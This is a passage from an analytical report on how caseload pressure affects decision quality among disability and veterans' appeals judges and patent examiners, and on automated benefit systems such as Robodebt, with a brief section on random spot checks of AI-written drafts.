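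If EOIR brings back automatic dismissals, the experience of 2002 suggests that many of the appeals will reach the circuit courts, where people can challenge a Board dismissal. Those courts now have less power to correct mistakes. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* that they must accept the agency's view of whether undisputed facts amount to persecution, unless any reasonable decision-maker would have to disagree. The Court relied on a 1996 statute, so this deference is open and deliberate, unlike the drift that Huang measured. García Hernández objects that the justices overlooked the workload of the judges and Board members whose decisions now carry more weight.

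## Disability and veterans' appeals: output targets and quality checks

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to people whose health keeps them from working, and more than a thousand administrative law judges hear appeals from those it refuses. Like immigration judges, these judges are agency employees, and in 2007 they too received a yearly output target. The immigration judges' quota was associated with more removal orders, and so more refusals. Disability judges argued that pressure for speed would have the opposite effect in their hearings, leading them to award benefits too easily.

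### How a claim reaches a judge

A state agency makes the first decision. An applicant qualifies if a physical or mental condition prevents any substantial paid work and has lasted a year, is likely to last that long, or is likely to end in death. An applicant who is refused can, in most states, ask another team in the same office to reconsider, and can then request a hearing.

The judge does not have to defer to the earlier refusals. According to *Inconsistency and Angst in District Court Resolution of Social Security Disability Appeals* (Krent and Morris, 2016), the judge can question the claimant, hear medical and job experts and order further examinations. Nobody appears for the agency, while about 77% of claimants have a representative. Once the judge decides, a staff decision writer drafts the opinion from the judge's instructions, and the judge edits and signs it.

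Many claims depend on pain or mental illness, for which no laboratory test can determine how much a person can work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimated in *Social Security Disability* (2017) that the chance of an award on a typical claim could differ by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge. Judges disagree so much that it is hard to say which decisions are errors, and this affects nearly all the evidence on the target.

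### The target of 500 to 700 decisions

In October 2007, SSA's chief administrative law judge asked every judge to issue 500 to 700 "legally sufficient" decisions a year, as one of 38 measures to reduce a backlog. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2021) reports that SSA had no record of the analysis behind this range. Officials told GAO that their predecessors had looked at past output, consulted some regional managers and found that most judges already decided at least 500 cases a year.

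GAO's own figures don't support that. The share of judges reaching 500 was 34% in fiscal year 2005, 41% in 2006 and 43% in 2007. The figures include judges who worked only part of the year, so those who worked the whole year did better, but a sizable number of them must have fallen short too. Melissa McIntosh, the president of the judges' union, told Federal Times in 2021 that SSA had never had any data, rather than just failing to document it.

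The number worked much like a completion quota, although SSA described it as an expectation. From 2014 the agency added supporting targets, which eventually became an average of 50 scheduled hearings a month and deadlines for each stage of a case. Judges who missed these targets could lose permission to work from home. Between fiscal years 2008 and 2020, SSA reprimanded 48 judges over productivity and removed two of them.

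SSA counted each case once, whether it ended in a full decision or a dismissal, for instance because the claimant failed to appear. A second hearing to fill a gap in the evidence therefore added nothing to the count.

The average case file grew from 166 pages in 2008 to 940 in 2020, but the target stayed the same. A judge who works 1,900 hours a year and decides 500 cases has 3.8 hours for each. Reading 940 pages in that time would require more than four pages a minute and leave no time for the hearing or the decision. Judges presumably don't give every page equal attention, and many files contain duplicates. Still, judges told GAO that a few sentences in hundreds of pages of medical notes can change the result.

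Despite the larger files, 81% of fully available judges reached 500 in fiscal year 2019. SSA officials attributed this to closer supervision and almost 700 new decision writers. The writers also had quotas, and their minimum output rose from 70% of the national average in 2017 to 95% in 2019. Judges in seven of GAO's 13 discussion groups complained of drafts with errors such as missing sections or incomplete sentences, and said that a bad draft could take hours to fix. Judges in three groups blamed the writers' quotas. If they were right, the judges' work fixing drafts used up some of the time that SSA saved on writing them, much as in Bartolucci and Vivo's model.

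GAO also surveyed 54 judges in six offices. Forty-seven thought the target was too high, and 47 said SSA put too much emphasis on productivity, but 34 said its emphasis on quality was about right. The sample does not represent all judges, and people who dislike a quota have a reason to say it harms quality.

### Why an award can be quicker

A claimant who loses can appeal to SSA's Appeals Council and then to a federal court. At the time of Krent and Morris's study, the courts sent back close to half of the denials they reviewed, so a judge who denied a claim had to explain the denial well enough for it to survive a challenge. An award usually ends the case. SSA cannot appeal it to a court, although the Appeals Council can review it on its own initiative before payments begin.

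If the file is strong enough, a judge can grant a claim *on the record*, from the documents alone and without a hearing. In November 2007, a month after the target, SSA gave senior staff attorneys the same power in order to reduce the backlog. The attorneys could not deny claims, so any case they did not grant went on to a judge. By 2010 they were issuing about 45,000 such awards a year (Hoynes, Maestas and Strand, *Social Security Disability Reform and Implications for Employment*, 2023).

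Judges therefore hear much more about mistaken denials than about mistaken awards. A court may send a mistaken denial back with an explanation of what was wrong.

For an immigration judge, the quick decision is often to order the removal of someone who missed a hearing. In disability cases it is often to award benefits, though a judge can also dismiss the claim of someone who does not appear. Judges in a hurry probably lean toward whichever outcome takes less work in their system.

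### The judges' lawsuit

The dispute over productivity is much older than the 2007 target. GAO's *Social Security Administration Policies for Managing Its Administrative Law Judges* (1981) recorded judges' belief that efforts to raise their output were illegal. In 2013 the judges' union and three judges sued. They argued that SSA enforced the target as a quota and that the quota led judges to award benefits they would have denied with more time. This, they argued, violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that protects such judges from agency direction when they conduct hearings.

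The trial court dismissed the case, and a federal appeals court agreed in *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin* (Posner, 2015). Richard Posner, one of the two circuit judges who had suggested that busy appeals courts defer more, wrote the opinion and treated the target as a quota for the sake of argument. A higher quota changes an employee's working conditions. A separate civil service law governs those conditions and gives no remedy against higher quotas.

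The judges could still have had a case if SSA had set the quota to get more awards. But they had not alleged this, and the agency had good reason to want fewer, since the disability trust fund was close to running out. In Posner's view, an unintended side effect of a genuine production quota did not violate the judges' independence.

Posner compared the judges to a worker who removes bones from chickens on a conveyor belt. If the belt speeds up, the worker misses more bones, but nobody would say that the employer has interfered with the worker's independence. Conversely, he argued, if SSA hired more judges, each would have more time and might deny more claims, yet nobody would call the hiring unlawful interference. But he said that a rule limiting hearings to 15 minutes might do enough damage to raise a constitutional problem.

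The court accepted that quotas can reduce quality but did not decide whether this one did. Judge Kenneth Ripple agreed with the result but objected to a test that depends on the agency's motives, because courts would have to investigate what officials intended and because well-meant measures can also seriously damage the work of judging. He thought Congress had kept oversight of such damage mostly for itself, though a claimant might conceivably raise it in court. Such challenges would do little to correct mistaken awards, because the recipients have no reason to sue.

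### Whether faster judges award more

Judges told Krent and Morris that the colleagues with the highest output granted claims routinely because awards were quicker to write up. In the data Krent and Morris assembled on 1,509 judges from fiscal years 2009 to 2011, those who decided more cases did award benefits more often, but only slightly. The correlation was 0.15, so differences in output account for about 2% of the variation in award rates. Award rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so by a rough calculation, a judge whose output was one standard deviation above average awarded benefits about two points more often.

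Even this small link doesn't show that speed causes awards. If awards take less time than denials, a judge who grants most claims out of sympathy will also finish more cases. The correlation would appear even if the target had never changed a decision.

The union's argument fits a small group of extreme judges better. At the request of two congressional chairmen, SSA's inspector general looked for judges who had completed at least 700 cases and awarded benefits in at least 85% of their decisions in any two fiscal years from 2007 to 2013. *Administrative Law Judges with Both High Dispositions and High Allowance Rates* (2014) identifies 44, about 4% of the total. The inspector general's staff randomly sampled 275 of these judges' awards and sent 216 that looked questionable to SSA's quality reviewers.

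| What the two reviews found | Awards in sample | Estimated wrong awards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspector general found the decision well supported | 31 | 0 |
| Inspector general questioned it, SSA's reviewers accepted it | 88 | 0 |
| SSA's reviewers would have denied the claim | 5 | 5 |
| SSA's reviewers would have sent it back to the judge | 108 | 29 |
| SSA's reviewers would have made another change or correction | 15 | 0 |
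| Important documents were missing | 28 | 4 |
| Total | 275 | 38 |

The inspector general estimated that 38 of the 275 claims, or 14%, should have been denied. In only five of those did a reviewer read the file and conclude that the claimant should not have won. The other 33 are an estimate based partly on the outcomes of earlier cases sent back to the same judges. From this sample, the office projected about 24,900 improper awards over seven years, at a cost of more than $2 billion.

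Many more awards had poor explanations. SSA's reviewers would have returned 108 awards, nearly four in ten, to the judge, although many of those claimants would probably have won again. One would expect this pattern if judges cut corners because nobody would challenge the result. But the inspector general had no comparison sample from ordinary judges, so we can't tell from these figures how much worse the 44 judges were. SSA's staff also often disagreed with the inspector general's reviewers, accepting 41% of the decisions they had questioned.

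*Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025), a more recent audit by the inspector general, examined the 12 judges who awarded benefits most often in fiscal year 2023 and the 12 who did so least often. Nine of the 12 most generous judges decided fewer cases than the average for other judges in their office, although they should have decided more if awards were faster than denials. Eleven of the 12 strictest judges also decided fewer, which fits the idea that denials take longer. The inspector general did not know why. SSA had no minimum output that year, so the generous judges had less reason to hurry than the 44 judges in the earlier audit.

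### What happened when caseloads rose

*Workplace disruptions, judge caseloads, and judge decisions* (Shumway and Wilson, 2022) comes closer to measuring cause and effect. It examines what happened when a judge retired and the remaining judges had to take on more work. A retirement has little to do with the strength of the claims the other judges decide, and features of the appeal process let the researchers estimate the effect of a higher caseload while holding the mix of cases fixed.

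The remaining judges' output rose by 5% for six months. The share of their decisions that favoured the claimant fell by 1%, whereas the union had predicted a rise. Shumway and Wilson estimate that 16,600 claimants in their data missed out on benefits they would have received without the disruption.

One possible reason is that judges have a duty to gather missing evidence, even for claimants who have a lawyer. A judge with less time may do less of this, and a claim with gaps in its medical record is easier to deny. This effect would outweigh the time a judge saves by writing up an award instead of a denial. This explanation is a guess, and retirements may also change an office in other ways, such as by removing an experienced colleague whom others consulted.

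The result is good evidence against a general rule that busier disability judges award more. It is weaker evidence about the 44 extreme judges, because a temporary 5% rise is very different from deciding 700 or more cases year after year. GAO's 2017 study also found no apparent relationship between award rates and the share of backlogged claims in a hearing office, though that comparison is only a correlation.

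### Why awards fell while the target stayed

Hoynes and colleagues studied 4.1 million appeal decisions from 2007 to 2015. In that period, the share of claimants who won fell by 22 percentage points from its 2008 peak of 69%. The target was in force for nearly the whole period, so if it raised the share of awards, something else lowered it by more.

Part of the fall is explained by SSA hiring many new judges after a long pause in hiring and introducing training meant to make decisions follow agency policy more closely. Cases mostly go to the judges in an office at random, and judges took the training at different times, so the researchers could compare how different judges decided similar claims.

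Judges hired in 2008 had an award rate 3.4 percentage points lower than judges already in place, and judges hired in 2015 had a rate 13.9 points lower. The 2015 hires received the new training from the start, so their gap combines the effects of the training and of being new. Among judges already in place, the training lowered the award rate by 2.1 points.

These and related changes account for 6 to 8 percentage points of the decline, or 28% to 36% of it. The upper figure includes changes in how offices used on-the-record awards. Offices where more judges made such awards had higher award rates overall, which supports some administrators' suspicion that these quick awards were raising the overall rate. Changes in the claimants and the economy explain very little, and about two thirds of the decline remains unexplained. The target applied to all judges at once, so the study cannot isolate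 its effect.

The study also does not establish whether the stricter decisions were better. It follows claimants' earnings for four years and estimates that, for people on the borderline, being denied benefits raised the chance of having any job by 22 percentage points and the chance of earning more than the programme's limit by 14. Some borderline awards had therefore gone to people who could do substantial work, and denying those claims may have corrected an error. But most of the people denied did not return to work at all, and some may have been entitled to benefits.

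### Disability hearings after the pandemic

The pressure on judges later eased because fewer cases arrived. The number of people waiting for a hearing decision fell from more than a million in fiscal year 2016 to about 418,000 at the end of 2020. In fiscal year 2023, 1,251 judges completed an average of 301 cases each, well below the old minimum of 500. According to the 2025 audit, SSA set no minimum that year but still expected a "sufficient" number.

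SSA officials still considered the target of 500 to 700 reasonable in August 2024, according to the recommendations page for GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2021). They did not hold judges to it because there were too few cases to schedule, but said it could become relevant again if appeals increased. They had no plans to carry out the review that GAO wanted.

Two agreements with the union reduced the pressure. Since October 2022, judges no longer have to schedule a set number of hearings to work from home. An April 2022 agreement limits how many potentially complex cases, such as those with very large files, SSA can schedule for one judge on one day without the judge's consent. This is a small limit on throughput, but unlike the annual target, it takes account of the work in each case.

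So far, automation has been used in these hearings mainly to help reviewers. Since 2018, SSA has had software that scans draft decisions for possible quality problems, and in 2019 it required decision writers to train on the software. In 2020, it added a tool that finds possible duplicate pages in a file so staff can remove them. GAO did not test how well either tool works.

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether lighter caseloads have made decisions more accurate. In 2016, when the backlog was near its peak, SSA cut back two of its five quality reviews because it needed the staff to speed up claims. It later dropped one review as a duplicate and adopted a single measure of "performance accuracy". According to the recommendations page for GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017), SSA had decided as of August 2024 not to publish its performance measures for judges.

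According to the 2025 audit, the Appeals Council agreed with most of the 24 extreme judges in more than 70% of the decisions it reviewed, and it concluded that the judges' decisions were generally accurate. But the Council reviewed as few as two decisions for some judges, and it checks only whether substantial evidence supports a decision and whether the judge made a serious legal error.

A decision can pass that test even if another judge would have decided the other way. One of the extreme judges awarded benefits in 91% of decisions, while another in the same office did so in 21%. SSA assigns hearings in rotation, so the two judges' claimants should have been broadly similar. Both judges could score well on accuracy even though the outcome for many of those claimants depended on which judge heard their case.

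### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears appeals from veterans after the Department of Veterans Affairs refuses them benefits. GAO counted 101 judges at the Board in September 2020 and found that it had output goals for the whole organisation but none for individual judges. For nearly 15 years, the Board also ran a quality programme that amounted to a large randomised experiment.

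The programme picked 5% to 10% of judges' draft opinions at random and sent them to a team of full-time staff attorneys. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so the judge could correct the opinion before it went out. The programme's official purposes were to measure the Board's accuracy and to reduce the number of decisions reversed on appeal.

Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, used the Board's internal records on nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016 to test whether the quality review worked. Attorneys reviewed a random selection of drafts, so the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been otherwise alike. If the attorneys' memos were catching errors that mattered, veterans should have appealed fewer of the reviewed decisions, and the courts should have reversed fewer. The review had no appreciable effect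 on appeals or reversals. The estimates are precise, so a lack of data does not explain the result.

The attorneys reviewed decisions full-time and read only a small fraction of the Board's output, so they did not lack time. Ho and colleagues conclude from the internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because correcting errors conflicted with reaching the Board's "accuracy" goal.

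The same review produced both the corrections and the score, which created a conflict. Each error an attorney reported gave a judge the chance to fix an opinion, but it also made the Board look less accurate. An organisation can raise its score by improving its decisions, but it is easier to count fewer things as errors. Under a narrow definition, a draft can count as accurate even if it has a weakness that would lead a court to send it back. The judge then receives no memo about the weakness, and the veteran has to appeal.

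Judges might write all their drafts more carefully if they know that any draft may be reviewed. The experiment would miss this benefit, because it compares reviewed cases with unreviewed ones and both would improve equally. But judges would have to expect the reviewing attorneys to find real problems, which seems less likely if the attorneys were letting so many through.

SSA used review differently, and its approach seems to have changed what judges did. In its *focused reviews*, staff read an average of 99 past decisions by a judge with an unusual record, then gave the judge or the office feedback. Hoynes and colleagues estimate that judges' award rates fell by 4.5 percentage points after such a review. Some of that drop might have happened anyway, since SSA picked these judges for their extreme records, and a lower award rate doesn't necessarily mean more accurate decisions. Still, a judge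 who learns of a repeated mistake can avoid it in hundreds of later cases, while a memo about one draft may correct only that draft.

### What this means for spot checks of AI output

An organisation with too many AI drafts to read may check a random sample, as the Board did, but this corrects few errors by itself. In the two-reviewer office, 48 of the 480 drafts each week contain an error. A 10% sample takes 24 hours to check properly and includes about five of the faulty drafts, of which the reviewers would catch about four. The other 44 or so faulty drafts go out uncorrected.

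The sample is more useful as a measurement, if the reviewers count errors honestly. Four errors in 48 drafts means an apparent accuracy of 92%, slightly above the true 90%. But if the office promises its clients 97% accuracy and tells the reviewers to record only errors that nobody could dispute, they might record only one of the four. The reported accuracy would then be 98%, which meets the promise, but 47 faulty drafts would go out instead of 44.

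Spot checks could in principle improve AI drafts more than they improved the decisions of the Board's judges. If one model writes all the drafts, it may make the same mistake in many of them, so finding it once in the sample can lead to a correction that improves the rest. For the same reason, a narrow definition of error does more harm, because each problem that reviewers don't count may be present in dozens of drafts that nobody reads.

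The Board's experience suggests that people should not produce the score that measures their own performance. A separate team could define and count errors, while reviewers who correct drafts get credit for what they find. Planting errors in drafts, as Reid and colleagues recommend, would show how many the reviewers miss. Any organisation that picks its sample at random and keeps records can also use Ho and colleagues' method, which is to compare the complaints, appeals and repairs that follow checked and unchecked drafts. If the two groups do equally badly, the checks are not catching the errors that matter, even if the accuracy score is high.

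## Patent examination: less time per application, more patents granted

Studies of judges rarely show how the same person decides similar cases with less time. Thousands of promotions at the US Patent and Trademark Office allow that comparison. Each promotion cuts the hours a patent examiner can spend on each application, while the applications stay much the same.

### What an examiner does

A patent application describes an invention and lists *claims*, numbered sentences that define what the applicant wants to own. The examiner searches the *prior art* (earlier patents, applications and other publications) and compares it with the claims. Some grounds for rejection need no search, such as a description that does not explain the invention properly, but showing that a claim lacks novelty or is obvious does require one. A claim lacks novelty if a single earlier document already covers it,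 and it is *obvious* if a skilled person could easily have worked it out from what was already known. Obviousness usually takes the longest to show, because the examiner has to find documents that each cover part of the invention and explain why anyone would have combined them.

The examiner then writes to the applicant, who can amend the claims or argue back. The whole process takes the examiner an average of 19 hours, spread over several years. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't set out a reason for rejecting it has to grant it. Granting requires almost no written justification, so, as in disability hearings, a favourable decision is usually quicker than an unfavourable one.

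The office controls examiners' time through a completion quota. Examiners earn at most two credits per application, and the office presses them to meet a credit target every two weeks. The hours allowed per application depend on the technical field and the examiner's pay grade. These hours have hardly changed since 1976, apart from an increase of two hours per application in 2010.

### The same examiner with less time

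In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman studied about 9,000 examiners and more than a million applications that the patent office finished between 2002 and 2012. Each promotion cuts the hours an examiner is allotted per application by roughly 10% to 15%, although the last two cuts are closer to 8%. An examiner at GS-14, the highest grade in the main analysis, gets about half as much time per application as one at GS-7. Supervisors assign applications within a field more or less at random, so promoted examiners should not be getting easier ones.

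| Pay grade | Hours per application, simple tools | Hours per application, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 | Same, after separating out experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 points | 3.3 points |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 points | 4.9 points |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |
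| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 points | 8.4 points |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 points | 10.3 points |

The last two columns compare examiners with their own earlier records and allow for changes that affected the whole office in a given year. On that comparison, the grant rate rises by 10 to 19 percentage points as the time per application falls by half. (Frakes and Wasserman put the range at 9 to 19 in a summary of an earlier version.) This is a large change, since the office granted 68% of the applications in the data. If every examiner had as much time as those at GS-7, the office would issue an estimated 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

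Promoted examiners also seem to search less and to make fewer obviousness rejections, which are the most laborious kind. Obviousness rejections average 45% of all rejections, and their share fell by about five percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14. Examiners also found a smaller share of the prior art cited in granted patents, with applicants supplying the rest. The examiners' share fell by five points, or by two after separating out the effect of experience. This share is a crude measure of searching, and it leaves out rejected applications.

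Frakes and Wasserman could separate the effect of promotion from that of seniority because examiners reach each grade at different speeds. An examiner's grant rate jumps when a promotion cuts the hours allowed per application, then drifts down while the examiner stays in that grade. Examiners with more than eight years at GS-14 have a grant rate over five percentage points lower than when they reached the grade, so they don't seem to become more lenient with seniority. They also get pay rises during those years, so higher pay doesn't explain the jumps. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to prepare rejections faster, until the next promotion cuts their time again. This evidence comes mostly from the higher grades, because only 16% of examiners stay at GS-7 for more than a year.

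Lighter supervision is harder to rule out. A senior colleague has to approve the decisions of lower-grade examiners, and the last two promotions remove this check in stages. Most of the rise in grants comes earlier, but supervisors may informally relax their checks before the rules allow it. Frakes and Wasserman reply that obviousness rejections fell most, which they think fits time pressure better than slacking. This is not very convincing, since an examiner who was slacking would presumably drop the most laborious work first. The drift between promotions is better evidence, because supervisors would have to loosen their checks at each promotion and then slowly tighten them again to produce it.

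### Whether the extra patents are mistakes

Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time apply the legal standards correctly on average. If junior examiners with plenty of time are overcautious and reject good inventions, some of the extra grants would be corrections. Huang had the same difficulty with the missing reversals in the appeals courts, but US patent decisions can be compared with those of other patent offices. Many US applicants also apply to the European and Japanese offices, which use broadly similar standards and spend more on each application.

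The study covers about 172,000 US patents whose owners also applied to both foreign offices, and 44% succeeded at both. Patents that US examiners granted at GS-14 were seven percentage points less likely to succeed at both than those they granted at GS-7. This gap is an average over all the patents, including the many that an unhurried examiner would also have granted. On the larger estimate, the extra grants make up about a quarter of the patents issued at GS-14, so they would have to be about 27 points less likely than the others to succeed abroad for the average to fall by seven points. The smaller estimate implies an even wider gap.

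The foreign offices are an imperfect benchmark because companies probably choose their better inventions for foreign filing, may let a foreign application lapse for business reasons, and may end up with different claims in each country. But these factors seem unlikely to change when a US examiner gets promoted.

A review in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars discuss new work, describes a later article by the same pair, *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*. The review reports that later challenges within the United States also suggest more mistakes among the extra patents. Applicants rejected by hurried examiners are no more likely to appeal, so there is no sign of a matching rise in wrongful rejections.

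In another study, however, Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners close to a deadline often issue rushed, weak rejections, so time pressure can cause mistaken rejections as well as mistaken grants. A weak rejection usually leads to another round of letters, in which the examiner can correct it, while a mistaken grant ends the examination. This may be why the lasting errors are mostly grants.

### The cost of more examination time

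The best-known argument against spending more on examination is Mark Lemley's *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001). Only a minority of patents are ever licensed or end up in court, so Lemley thought it better to save close scrutiny for the few that turn out to be valuable than to waste it on all of them. In the two-reviewer office, this would be like approving most items after a short check and waiting to see which ones people dispute.

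Lemley had to guess some of the numbers. Frakes and Wasserman estimated them from their data, and Jotwell gives their figures for doubling examination time:

| Yearly effect of doubling examination time | Size | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer lawsuits over patents | 2,400 fewer pairings of a patent and a lawsuit | over $490 million saved |
| Fewer challenges before the office's own trial board | about 270 fewer | over $110 million saved |
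| Fewer rounds of letters with applicants | 0.56 fewer letters per application | about $300 million saved |
| More examiner time | twice the hours | $660 million spent |

The savings come to more than $900 million, but the first two rows add up to about $600 million, which is less than the cost. The case therefore depends on examiners sending fewer letters when they have more time, and the reviewer asks whether they would. A fifth of the predicted saving on letters would be enough to break even, though.

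The reviewer also wonders whether $660 million is too low, since the office budgets nearly $3 billion a year for its patent work, and whether the office could hire enough good examiners. If the true cost were 40% higher, the listed savings would no longer cover it. But the estimate leaves out the wider harm of mistaken patents, such as higher prices and competitors avoiding some research. Nobody has a reliable figure for that harm, and it could easily be larger than the items in the table.

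Frakes and Wasserman suggest smaller cuts in hours per application at promotion, or phasing in each cut over a year so that examiners can adjust. Neither change would require the office to double anything at once. They would pay for the extra hours with higher fees. Without more money, inventors would wait longer, and managers may give speed too much weight because a backlog is much easier to see than a bad patent.

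The fee system adds to this pressure. In 2016 an average examination cost about $4,200, but a large company paid only $1,600 up front, according to Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents*. The office makes up much of the difference from fees it collects only if it grants the patent. Their earlier research found that the office granted more patents when it was short of money. A sudden rise in applications would therefore increase the workload and, at least at first, leave the office with less money for each examination.

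### AI drafting and the Japanese surge

Japan had such a rise in December 2025, when the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 patent applications, according to its *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026). That was about 2.7 times as many as in either November 2025 or December 2024. Naito notes that the trade press, particularly Nikkei xTECH, linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

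The surge lasted one month. The Japan Patent Office counted 20,776 applications in January 2026, 3% fewer than a year earlier, and 22,502 in February, 2% more than a year earlier. If AI drafting had spread widely among applicants, filings should have stayed high. The spike looks more like a few applicants filing very large batches. They may well have used AI to write them, but monthly totals cannot confirm the batches or the use of AI.

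The extra applications had hardly reached examiners by the end of the year. In Japan, examination starts only after someone requests it and pays, which can happen up to three years after filing. The Japan Patent Office received about 20,000 such requests in December, only 6% more than in the previous December. Much of the work from the roughly 50,000 extra applications could therefore arrive as late as the end of 2028, if the applicants decide to pay for examination.

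This also limits what the office's latest figures can show about quality, since they mostly describe applications from before the surge. The share of applications that led to a patent stayed fairly steady at 61.7%, and applicants waited an average of 9.1 months for a first response, according to Mondaq's *Japan Patent Office Publishes Its Yearly Status Report for 2026* (2026).

Filing trends vary elsewhere. Worldwide, patent applications rose 6% to a record 3.9 million in 2025, the fastest growth in nearly a decade, according to United Nations figures reported in Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026). Japan's increase equaled almost a quarter of that growth, and Indian applications rose 37.5%. But US filings fell 9% to their lowest level since 2019 (Davis, *US Patent Applications Plunge After Years Of Growth*, 2026), and applications to the European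 Patent Office rose only 1.4% (Saiganak, *EPO Technology Dashboard 2025 Released*).

American applicants had the same AI tools as everyone else, so easier drafting alone evidently does not flood a patent office with applications. An applicant still has to pay fees, usually hires a lawyer, and needs an invention that seems worth the expense.

Patent offices can use AI too. In October 2025 the US office began a pilot in which software searches the prior art before an examiner starts work and sends the applicant a ranked list of up to ten documents. Faster searching would give examiners back some of the time they lose when they are promoted. They would still have to explain why a combination of documents makes a claim obvious, and automation bias could lead them to look no further than the list. A rise in applications could also cancel the benefit. In Naito's example, an agency's applications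 triple while better screening halves its error rate, and it still approves 50% more harmful applications than before.

### Fees, claim limits and the 2007 rule

Patent offices already charge more for applications that take longer to read. The European office charges for each claim beyond 15 and each page beyond 35. In Japan, a request for examination costs 138,000 yen plus 4,000 yen per claim. The US office charges extra for additional claims and for very long applications.

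Naito collects other research on how applicants have adapted to these charges. After the European office introduced its fees for excess claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection, mainly by dropping layers of narrower claims. This probably saved examiners some work. Other responses save the applicant money without making the application much quicker to examine. In the United States, where claims beyond the twentieth cost extra but length is nearly free, descriptions have been getting longer for more than two decades. When Canada introduced claim fees, one law firm advised combining several claims into a single claim that lists them as alternatives, each of which the examiner still has to check.

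In August 2007, the US patent office tried to introduce rules limiting claims and repeat applications. Applicants can restart the process after a final rejection by filing again, so the office can never permanently reject an application if its owner keeps refiling. According to Frakes and Wasserman, the office complained that repeat filings were having "a crippling effect" on examination. These filings made up over 40% of its backlog.

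The new rules let an applicant file two follow-on applications and one request for further examination without giving a reason. They also allowed up to 25 claims, including at most five independent ones, which do not build on another claim. An applicant who wanted more had to search the prior art and explain in writing why the claims deserved a patent, which would have moved part of the examiner's work to the applicant who created it.

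The drug company GlaxoSmithKline and an inventor, Triantafyllos Tafas, sued. A judge stopped the change the day before it was due to take effect, as happened with the 2026 rule on immigration appeals. In *Tafas v. Doll* (2009), a panel of appeals judges found that the office had the power to make such rules, including the one on claims, but that the limit on follow-on applications conflicted with the patent statute. The full court agreed to rehear the case, but the office withdrew all the rules in October 2009 before it could, so nobody found out whether they would have improved examiners' work. Frakes and Wasserman were still recommending a limit on repeat applications in 2017.

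Japan has had more success with a narrower restriction. Since April 2022 it has banned "multi-multi" claims, partly to reduce the burden on examiners. A multi-multi claim refers to several other claims as alternatives, at least one of which does the same. In an application with ten claims, where each claim after the first refers to any one of the earlier claims, the tenth alone covers 256 versions of the invention.

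The share of Japanese applications containing such claims fell from about 65% before the ban to about 2.6% by 2025, according to patents.jp's *IP News Bulletin for Japan and China August 2026* (2026). The office offers a free program that finds these claims before filing, so the rule is easy to follow and takes no legal judgment to apply. Unlike the American rules, the ban also leaves applicants free to seek as much protection as they want. They can write out the combinations they care about as separate claims, but each one costs 4,000 yen, which gives them a reason to choose only a few.

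## Automated benefit and insurance decisions with little human checking

Most of the judges and patent examiners described so far read something before deciding, even though they had too little time. Some agencies and companies have instead let software produce unfavourable decisions that people barely looked at or never saw. Australia's Robodebt scheme billed people for supposed welfare overpayments. MiDAS, a computer system in Michigan, found that people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, uses a process called PxDx to select bills to reject.

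The Australian, Michigan and Cigna systems are all older than generative AI and follow fixed rules, but they reduced the work of producing an unfavourable decision to almost nothing. Australia and Michigan stopped reviewing many decisions before they took effect. Cigna kept a doctor's signature on each denial, but its critics argue that the doctors review claims in name only.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | PxDx |
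| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volume before | about 20,000 checks a year | unclear | Cigna paid many such claims unread |
| Volume after | about 20,000 letters a week in late 2016 | about 68,000 fraud findings in 22 months | over 300,000 denials in two months of 2022 |
| Human check before | staff looked into mismatches | staff decided whether there was fraud | a nurse and a doctor, if a claim was worth reviewing |
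| Human check after | mostly none | none for most findings, an investigator for the rest | a doctor's signature on a batch |
| Measured error rate | none | 85% without an investigator, 44% with one | none published |
| Who had to seek a correction | the person billed | the person accused, until the state reopened the cases | the patient or the patient's doctor |

### Robodebt and income averaging

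Australians on unemployment benefits report their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depends on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office usually has only the yearly total each employer paid them. Robodebt compared the two sets of records. When they didn't match, the software could spread the yearly total evenly over the fortnights and treat the result as the person's real earnings, a method called *income averaging*.

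Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. (The amounts are invented, but the real rules work similarly.) Two people each earn $26,000 in a year, claim the benefit for 13 of the 26 fortnights and report their earnings correctly. One earns $1,000 every fortnight. The other has no work for 13 fortnights, then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming.

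| Per fortnight on the benefit | Steady earner | Uneven earner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real earnings | $1,000 | $0 |
| Correct payment | $175 | $600 |
| Earnings according to the average | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Payment according to the average | $175 | $175 |
| False debt over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,525 |

Averaging yearly income gives the right result for the steady earner but a false debt of $5,525 for the person whose earnings varied. The errors also tend to make debts too large, because people claim unemployment benefits when they have little work, and a yearly average usually overstates what they earned in those fortnights.

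Before Robodebt, staff investigated income mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. Under the scheme, the department asked recipients to explain the mismatch, often years after the job had ended, and used their average income if they could not. This cut the department's work on each case to almost nothing, mainly by shifting it to recipients. According to figures widely reported at the time, the department went from about 20,000 checks a year to about 20,000 letters a week, though not every letter led to a debt.

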